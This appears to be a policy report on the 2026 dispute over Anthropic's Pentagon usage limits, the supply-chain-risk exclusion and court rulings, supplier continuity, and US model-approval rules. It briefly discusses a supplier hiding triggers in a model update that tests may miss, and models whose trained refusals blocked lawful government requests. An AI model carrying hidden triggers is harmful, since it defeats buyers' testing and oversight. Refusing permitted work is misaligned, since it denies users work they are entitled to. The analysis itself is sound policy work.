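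If Michael's first version is right, the arrangement could never have worked in a scenario that SecurityWeek reports he has described, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. By Anthropic's account, its draft contract had already solved the problem. In either case, the signed contract should include any exception that matters in an emergency, so that the exception doesn't depend on what people remember from a meeting.

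### What other suppliers accepted

By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). About a week later, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified systems and accepted the "all lawful use" standard (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

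OpenAI announced its classified agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's exclusion. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had red lines against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it had a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so this restriction is narrower than it seems.

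OpenAI says later rule changes won't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the directive but not for "applicable law." OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. Running in the cloud makes that use harder, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for a weapon with a radio link.

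OpenAI got surveillance terms close to those Anthropic had wanted. An addition of March 2 bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also bars Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the models unless they sign a new agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves it open to dispute whether the ban covers data on Americans that an analyst collects while looking for something else. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked whether the agreements with all eight companies allow such incidental surveillance.

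Google's contract for classified work is known only through press reports. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing the news site The Information, reports that the two sides agreed the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, this wording would allow mass surveillance with proper human oversight and control. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google's statement, quoted by 9to5Google, supports the same two limits in similar words. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement includes "lawful use" language.

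When the War Department announced its eight classified agreements in May, it described their purpose as "lawful operational use" but did not define the phrase. Oracle (2026) wrote "lawful use" in its own announcement. In July, Warren was still requesting the full terms and asking whether they were the same for every company.

| Supplier | Permitted uses | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Supplier's technical control |
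|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | Everything except two uses | Banned, with missile defense allowed by its own account | Mass surveillance banned | None once the model is deployed |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Limited where existing rules require human control | Intentional surveillance banned | Runs its own filters |
| Google (as reported) | Lawful use | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | Must help adjust filters on request |
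| xAI | All lawful use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Oracle | Lawful use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The last column is surprising because, on paper, the more permissive supplier has more power over what happens during an operation. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept software that could block a request, while Anthropic insisted on its limits and had no means of enforcing them. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI uses its power, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the company's red lines would hold.

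### The argument for the clause

The Pentagon's case has three premises:

1. Lawful military decisions belong to officials who answer to the public and the courts.
2. A supplier can't foresee military operations, so any list of forbidden uses will sometimes forbid the wrong thing.
3. In a crisis, a private limit makes people unsure whether they may use the model, and hesitation can cost lives.

So the contract should permit every lawful use.

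Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). Emil Michael said more bluntly that a company that sells AI to the Department of War has to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, 2026). But the right to make a decision does not include a right to every product that might help carry it out. Public accountability is also weaker when Congress can't read the contracts.

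The second premise is true, and the missile question illustrates it well. But the premise supports narrow limits with written exceptions at least as well as it supports having no limits. The lawmakers who defined "lawful" couldn't foresee every operation either.

The third premise has the best evidence. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to Albergotti. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use of Claude. Even so, one question had made a contractor and its customer nervous. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports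 the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of an operation, but the doubt could still have done harm. Anthropic's partners had agreed to the usage policy too, and an engineer at one of them might have hesitated to help. An "any lawful use" clause removes only some of the doubt, because someone still has to decide whether a use is lawful, which can take a lawyer longer than deciding whether a weapon is autonomous. The clause also doesn't make the model more predictable, and the model may refuse or fail whatever the contract permits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, setting aside the talk of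 a kill switch at the appeals hearing, said the Pentagon still had a worry: "The model is unpredictable."

### The argument for limits

Anthropic's case also rests on three premises:

1. The company that made the model knows where it fails.
2. Existing law was written before this kind of surveillance was possible, so "lawful" includes things that no legislature has considered.
3. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's limits can choose another supplier.

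So a supplier may keep a few limits, even on lawful uses.

Amodei relied on the first premise in his argument about weapons. He wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to defense. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

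The objection is that Anthropic knows its model but can't see what the military does with it, while the Pentagon tests each new version on tasks like its own. The Pentagon may well know more than Anthropic about how the model fails on some military tasks. Knowledge of failures is also a better reason to share test results than to impose a permanent ban. Katsas exaggerated when he said at the hearing that AI three months from now will be totally different from today's, but a limit based on one model's weaknesses can easily remain in force after that model is replaced.

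Amodei's argument about surveillance relied on the second premise. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine millions of these records, which a person could hardly do, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Warren makes the same complaint about the law, noting that the Pentagon regularly buys such data and that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

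Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but objects to a company setting them, because nobody elected Anthropic's leaders and they or their successors could quietly revise the contract. Gantt notes that the company has already weakened its own Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for releasing dangerous models. He also thinks that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to act, and that an illusion of protection is worse than an obvious gap. This last claim is doubtful, because a contract that forbids a use may prevent some abuse while Congress debates, and the dispute over these two limits brought the gap far more public attention than it had before.

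The third premise depends on the market, because a buyer with only one usable supplier can't easily refuse that supplier's terms. Amodei said it was the Pentagon's prerogative to choose contractors that shared its vision, and the court agreed that the department could select any vendor it liked. But until xAI signed in February, Claude was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, and an official conceded to Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

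### A lawful use that the model does badly

Both arguments concern permission, so a useful test is a task that everybody permits. In a hypothetical case, an infantry company has surrounded a building and wants the people inside to surrender. A model translates the company's instructions into the local dialect, and a loudspeaker reads them out. This use is lawful and involves no autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. But the model was trained on very little text in this dialect and gets one sentence in eight seriously wrong. It translates "Leave your weapons and come out" as "Come out with your weapons", and the soldiers shoot the first three people who obey.

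An "any lawful use" clause permits this use, and Anthropic's two limits would too. A test with fifty sentences and one native speaker would have had a 99.9% chance of exposing at least one such error. The table adds other hypothetical cases.

| Use | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's two limits | What should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender instructions in a dialect the model barely knows | Permitted | Permitted | A test, which it would fail |
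| A gun on an uncrewed ship that shoots down drones by itself, with no tests yet | Permitted, though Directive 3000.09 requires tests | Probably forbidden | A test |
| The same gun after passing demanding tests at sea | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the exception for missile defense covers it | The test results and the directive's senior review |
| Accurate profiles of millions of Americans from purchased data | Permitted unless a law forbids it | Forbidden | Congress |

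Anthropic's limits would probably prevent a dangerous use in the second row, but they could also prevent a sound one in the third. The "any lawful use" clause permits both. Neither the limits nor the clause includes an error rate, a description of the users or a list of conditions, so neither is evidence that a system is fit for any use. Buyers should take Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons seriously as a warning from people who have tested the model, but Claude may still perform poorly at uses the company allows. xAI's acceptance of every lawful use shows that the company wanted the contract, but it isn't evidence of how well Grok performs.

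### Statutes and test-based limits

The weapons dispute was largely about reliability, which testers can measure, but the surveillance dispute was about whether the government should conduct such surveillance at all. Testing could not settle that question, because a model that built accurate profiles of millions of citizens would be fit for the purpose.

A limit on surveillance belongs in a statute, which would bind every supplier and agency and be visible to voters. It would also largely end the dispute over contract terms, because the "any lawful use" clause would not cover a use that Congress had banned. Gantt points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. That example also shows the weakness of relying on Congress, which acted only after years of abuse. A statute would be poorly suited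 to technical standards, because an error limit written for today's models could be obsolete before the law took effect.

For reliability, the contract or the buyer's own rules could instead permit a use only after the system has passed a named test. OpenAI's contract already has such a limit for weapons. It cites Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. A buyer could extend the idea to other dangerous uses. For the loudspeaker, the rule might let the system translate surrender instructions only into languages for which independent testers have shown that at most one sentence in 100 is seriously wrong. To show this, the testers would need about 300 varied sentences without a serious error. When a better model passes the test, the limit no longer applies, and no negotiation is needed to remove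 it.

A unit may urgently need to use a model in a way that has not been tested. The rule should therefore let a named senior officer waive the test in writing, for a few days at a time, after reading what testers and the supplier know about the model's failures. The officer would be accountable for the decision and would not have to call the supplier.

The contract should address three problems whichever side wins the argument about permission. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A buyer can prevent that by fixing the usage policy at signing and allowing changes only if both sides agree. The contract should also list the requests that the model or its filters will refuse, because a promise of any lawful use doesn't prevent those refusals. It should also require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses, even in uses the supplier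 has no right to forbid. If the supplier's tests show that the model handles the dialect poorly, the infantry company needs to know before anyone connects the loudspeaker.

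## Keeping, replacing and excluding a supplier

Usage terms do little for a unit that can't keep the model. A headquarters that relies on one supplier for its routine morning work can lose access within hours, as happened to several US agencies in February 2026. Continuity of supply means that a unit can keep doing an approved task with a system that has passed its tests, either because the model stays available and unchanged or because a tested replacement is ready.

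A supplier can interrupt a defense buyer's use of a language model by switching the model off, changing it or ending support for it, and the buyer's own government can interrupt it by banning the model. These risks need different remedies, though officials tend to treat them as a single problem of dependence. No contract with a supplier protects against a ban.

### Who can reach a model after delivery

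Emil Michael warned in a March 2 memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and after that it can't open, alter or shut down the weights. Any update is a new model that the Pentagon has to install.

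This evidence came from Anthropic's executives, but the government stopped contesting it. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

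The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with the next version of its model before delivering it. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon tests each new model and controls when it goes into use, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering. Her finding is fair given the court record, but it is too optimistic about the engineering, because tests are poor at finding hidden triggers. A buyer has that problem with every supplier. Declining a suspicious update also works only while the old version is still good enough for the job.

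A cloud provider or integrator that hosts the model could cut off access even if the developer can't, so the contract has to bind the host too. The buyer also needs a legal right to keep using the model, since a license can expire while the model file still works.

When the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier has far more control.

| Fear | Model on a government network | Model on the supplier's servers |
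|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches it off | The developer can't, but the host could | The supplier can, within seconds |
| The supplier changes it | Only if the buyer installs a new model | The supplier can replace the model or its filters under the same name |
| The supplier stops supporting it | It keeps running, but gets no successor and falls behind | It disappears on the retirement date |
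| The government bans it | The unit must remove it by the deadline | Access ends when the agency or the supplier complies |

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks falls between the two columns because the company runs the filters around its model. The buyer of any system should find out who could stop it immediately and how.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

On Friday, February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this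 would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity.

Michael finished his four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer sent a memo telling its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The memo also applied the ban to defense contractors' work. The deadline, counted from March 5, was September 1. On August 27, Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use", so the removal was probably unfinished.

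Civilian agencies moved faster, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the first week. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This was the right instruction, but it came three days after the ban. The department should have known the answers before it bought the product. Trade associations told the court that contractors faced a "compliance crisis" because their own products included work done with Claude. One company replaced Claude with a competing model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

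Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the other statute, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon could then exclude Anthropic from its contracts, and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could still buy it and contractors could use it in their other work.

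### An "adversary" or "any person"

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress was worried that a globalized technology industry would let enemies tamper with military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define "supply chain risk" in nearly the same way, but the dispute depended on the differences.

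| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to "disposition, or retirement" |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
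| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the information on it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

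### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its files contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

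Lin also found that the government violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond before the ban. She thought the security rationale was a pretext. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. In April, the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

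The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government's lawyers objected that ending its own purchases wouldn't keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Judge Lin pointed to the ordinary rules on excluded subcontractors, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and Claude may well be one. The Pentagon's worry was therefore more reasonable than her order suggests. But Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and the Pentagon could have addressed it with much less disruption by adding a clause to each contract listing the permitted models.

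### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under section 4713, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The fullest public account of how they read the definition is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

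The D.C. Circuit relied on two facts: the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had blocked government requests more than once, and there was doubt about whether the company's usage policy covered an overseas operation. The court rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon gave notice promptly after its decision and then heard the company's objections.

At the hearing in May, Henderson said she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness" and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", Axios reported. In her dissent, which CCIA quotes, she concluded that Congress aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary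 of the D.C. Circuit case, she thought Anthropic fell within the definition. The quotations show the opposite, so a "not" is probably missing from the summary.

The change from "adversary" to "any person" supports the majority's reading, since Congress presumably had a reason for making it. But "any person" only determines who can pose a risk, not whether "otherwise manipulate", at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, covers an open refusal. If it covers a refusal, a software company that limits the number of users also "denies" the use of its product. Suppliers' main protection would then be the finding of necessity, which the majority reviewed with extra deference.

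The majority's strongest fact is still a weak basis for singling out one company. Refusals trained into a model are present at delivery, and a buyer can find many of them by testing. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI, although the commercial version of GPT-5.2 refused nearly three times as many of the veterans' questions as the commercial Claude did in EdgeRunner's test.

### What the Pentagon was reacting to

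The courts' rulings on the definition can both stand because the courts were interpreting different statutes. Their constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The February 24 ultimatum supports this, because Anthropic could apparently have avoided the label by signing.

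Judge Lin had evidence against the government's case. The same restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the company. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government also told the court that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract allowed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, because signing would not have prevented secret tampering. The Pentagon could reply that a company's willingness to sign shows whether it can be trusted, but a company planning sabotage would have signed immediately.

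On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. Even Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, agreed after the California ruling that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

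The full court does not appear to have decided the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, so a program office should plan for either result. For now the exclusion stands. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them entirely goes further than the exclusion requires, but it may be the cheapest course for a small company that can't separate its Pentagon work from the rest. An office that removes Claude should keep its prompts and test results in case the full court reverses the ruling.

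### The withdrawal of June 2026

The Commerce Department also interrupted Anthropic's supply, using a different law. On June 12, it used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Most units could manage for 19 days without a drafting tool, but a unit that used such a model to translate intercepts would need a replacement the same day, and the supplier's promise of notice would not help.

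U.S. export controls pose a greater risk to allied ministries than to the Pentagon, because they are meant to limit what foreigners can obtain. A second American supplier would give the ministries little protection, since one order could cover both suppliers. A model downloaded to the ministries' own computers would keep running, though the ministries might not get its successor.

### A fixed version and notice of retirement

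A buyer can reduce most of these risks in the contract, which should first guarantee access to the accepted version for several times as long as a full test takes. If a full test takes 10 weeks and the supplier replaces its model every 13 weeks, each version would be both fully tested and current for only three weeks. In that case, the guarantee might need to last a year.

If the contract fixes the model version for a year, the unit misses a year of improvements, which is a lot in this market. The supplier has to keep the old model running on hardware it could use for a new one, and will charge for that. Attackers also get a year to study a target that doesn't change. The contract can still allow emergency security fixes to the filters, as long as the supplier reports them. A tool that only drafts letters doesn't need a fixed version.

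The supplier should also give notice before it retires a model, at least as far ahead as it takes to replace the model. The numbers below are illustrative guesses for one tool that sorts intelligence reports, with the steps done one after another.

| Step | Unprepared office | Prepared office |
|---|---|---|
| Find every system and contractor product that uses the model | 4 weeks | Done |
| Write the requirement and the test | 6 weeks | Done |
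| Choose a new supplier and sign a contract | 8 weeks | Done |
| Get the security authorization | 8 weeks | Done |
| Adapt the prompts and run the tests | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Retrain reviewers and run a trial with users | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 34 weeks | 4 weeks |

The Pentagon's removal memo allowed about 26 weeks, so the unprepared office would miss the deadline by two months. Even prepared offices could have trouble if they all had to switch at once. If a command had 40 such tools and enough testers to handle four at a time, it could replace only 24 in 26 weeks. The command should decide in advance which tools to replace first and which to turn off.

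The contract should also require the supplier to continue the service on the old terms during the changeover, whichever side ended the relationship. Amodei had offered this kind of help, but a buyer shouldn't have to depend on goodwill during a dispute.

### A second supplier

The prepared column assumes a second supplier whose model has already passed the buyer's test and holds a security authorization. Keeping one ready costs money every year, because the buyer has to pay for access and retest each new version. It is worth the money if

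*p* × *w* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of losing the main supplier without warning in a given year, *w* is the number of weeks of disruption avoided, *v* is the cost of a week without the system, and *c* is the yearly cost of the second supplier. With a 5% chance, 30 weeks saved and a yearly cost of $300,000, the second supplier pays for itself if losing the system costs more than $200,000 a week. Few drafting tools would qualify, but a system that a whole command uses to sort intelligence might. The buyer can't know *p* precisely, but after 2026 it would be hard to defend a value near zero.

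A second supplier is useful only if it doesn't fail when the first does. Two models from different developers may run in the same cloud or reach the unit through the same integrator, in which case one outage or contract dispute stops both. The safest backup is often a weaker model whose weights the buyer already holds, although the government could still ban it.

### Portable prompts and a rehearsal

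Integrators spend weeks adjusting standing instructions to one model's habits, and the same words may work badly with another. The buyer should own the instructions and store them as plain text outside the supplier's software, with a note on the purpose of each one, because a line such as "never leave the total blank" may exist only because of a quirk in the old model. The test set should contain correct answers that people have checked. If it uses the old model's answers instead, a better model will be marked wrong wherever the old one was mistaken. Integrators will charge more for a system that another company could take over, and the buyer will have to give up convenient features that only one supplier offers.

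Finally, the unit should practice switching to its backup model. Once a year, it could work with that model for a week, preferably in a quiet period, and record how long the switch took, which connections failed and how many mistakes the reviewers missed. If the staff get half as much done that week, they lose about 1% of a year's work. The main system should stay ready in case something urgent happens.

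Units that use a model for advice on the use of force should also spend a day working without any model, because one order could remove both suppliers. Staff who haven't sorted reports by hand for two years will be slow at it, and the commander should find out how slow before a crisis.

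## US rules for approving a model

A unit that wants to switch to its backup model needs permission, and in the US military it isn't obvious who can give it. Approval in the full sense is a named official's decision, based on stated evidence, that people may use a system for a stated purpose. Naming the official makes it clear who answers for a mistake, stating the evidence lets other people check it, and stating the purpose makes it clear when a new decision is needed.

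US officials make several decisions about a language model before a soldier uses it, but most of these decisions lack at least one of the three parts.

| Decision | Official | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | The authorizing official | Security controls | A level of data sensitivity, not a task |
| Signing the contract | The contracting officer | The supplier's offer | Whatever the contract describes, which may be very broad |
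| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | Test results, among other things | One particular autonomous weapon |
| Order to use GenAI.mil | The secretary of defense | None stated | Any workflow |

Only the review of autonomous weapons has all three, and it usually doesn't cover a model that just gives advice. Suppose a supply officer asks ChatGPT on GenAI.mil which battalions should get fuel first. The authorizing official decided that the portal may hold this kind of data, the contracting officer agreed to the terms, and the secretary told everyone to log in. None of them decided whether the model was good enough at allocating fuel, so the supply officer makes that decision by default, usually with no evidence.

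### Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to create a process closer to real approval. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the secretary of defense to set up a team led by the head of CDAO, the department's AI office, with members from the military services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for models it might use later. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security requirements and rules for accepting another agency's assessment.

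For a buyer, the team's two most important duties are to match the level of assessment to the risk of the use and to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving each "use case". Critics of general certificates have likewise proposed approving uses rather than models.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the team | June 1, 2026 |
| Name the organizations that will lead on each area of AI use | January 1, 2027 |
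| Finish the framework | June 1, 2027 |
| Finish assessing all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |
| Choose a successor to the team | June 30, 2030 |
| Dissolve the team | December 31, 2030 |

There is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon set up the team on time, though here too it has to brief only congressional committees.

The schedule sets a late deadline for the framework and leaves little time to apply it. GenAI.mil will have been open for almost 18 months when the framework is due, and the Pentagon will then have seven months to apply it to every major system. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If a quarter of those counted as major systems, testers would have to finish an assessment about every two days, including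 weekends.

Another problem is that the definition of a major system excludes dangerous tools with few users. At least 500 people in the department must use the system each year, and it must be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military operations, training, planning or the department's other work, which excludes very little. GenAI.mil almost certainly qualifies. A tool that ranks targets for a staff of 60 does not, even if its mistakes could kill many people. The user threshold keeps the number of assessments manageable, but it should be based on the harm a system could do. The Pentagon can fix this without new legislation, because nothing in the section stops it from assessing smaller systems.

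Systems used only for research or testing are also exempt until somebody deploys them for operational use. This exemption makes sense for a laboratory but is harder to apply to a department that calls its use of AI in the field an experiment.

Section 1533 requires assessments but not approval. It doesn't name the official who approves a use case, forbid anyone to use a model before approval, or require the Pentagon to withdraw a system that performs badly. The team could add all three to its guidelines.

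Two other sections of the same act could help. Section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, according to the Congressional Research Service. These are isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with models. Section 6603, written for the intelligence agencies, calls for testing standards that cover performance and safety in common uses of AI. If those standards are issued first, section 1533 lets the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments made under them.

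### The fiscal 2027 bills

Each year's defense act reuses the same section numbers. Section 1532 of the 2025 act concerns a plan for high-performance computing, while section 1532 of the 2026 act bans DeepSeek. The fiscal 2027 bills repeat the numbers of the 2026 act, so a contract clause that cites "section 1533" should give the year.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* refers to the act by the Senate bill's number, S. 4784. The NDAA does not appear to have become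 law by early December.

Provisions in either bill on rapid deployment or autonomous systems can still change or be dropped when the two chambers agree on a final text, so a program office shouldn't design its approval process around them yet. The deadlines in the 2026 act apply unless the new act changes them.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy, issued three weeks after the 2026 act became law, by contrast prioritizes speed. It directs the Department of War's CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". Nobody has to field every new model, but the department and its suppliers must be able to meet that deadline. Meeting it is to be "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that needs 60 days could lose to a faster one with a worse model.

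The strategy's only other primary criterion is the model's objectivity, and the strategy gave CDAO until April 9 to set benchmarks for it. Accuracy at a military task is not a primary criterion.

Hegseth also told the undersecretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". That could mean removing whatever slows testers down, such as a lack of data or computing power, or treating the tests themselves as an obstacle. The board could act on either reading. It can't waive the assessments that section 1533 requires, but it could probably waive the team's guidelines for new models, since those will be department policy rather than law.

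The strategy relies on "continuous field experimentation" instead of long tests before fielding. Operators get a tool, report on it within days and soon receive an improved version. CDAO must measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and project funding will depend largely on those measures. Effect on the mission is a good measure, but it is much harder to quantify than logins.

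The strategy also requires program managers to buy modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help. If program managers enforce that rule, replacing a model will be much easier.

CDAO's head now has two conflicting jobs. He leads the team that decides how to assess models, and he must report every month on how fast models reach their users. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that these speed measures "will become the new benchmarks for programs across the department". A test that delays a model makes the monthly numbers worse, and there is no monthly report on quality. His supervisor is not well placed to correct this. According to GAO, CDAO has answered since August 2025 to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who also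 runs the Barrier Removal Board. Before then, CDAO's head reported directly to the deputy secretary.

### How ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the strategy's flagship project, has fallen behind the pace the strategy sets. When it opened in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on it. In January, Hegseth promised Grok within the month. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT was coming. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, reported a new date for ChatGPT, but it was not added then either. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the addition to "months of security testing".

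The 203-day wait isn't directly comparable to the 30-day target. The target counts from the day a developer releases a model, and OpenAI's announcement wasn't a release. A new service also needs its own authorization, while a new version of a model inside an authorized service may need much less. The wait still shows that access can be slow even when the decision to buy is quick.

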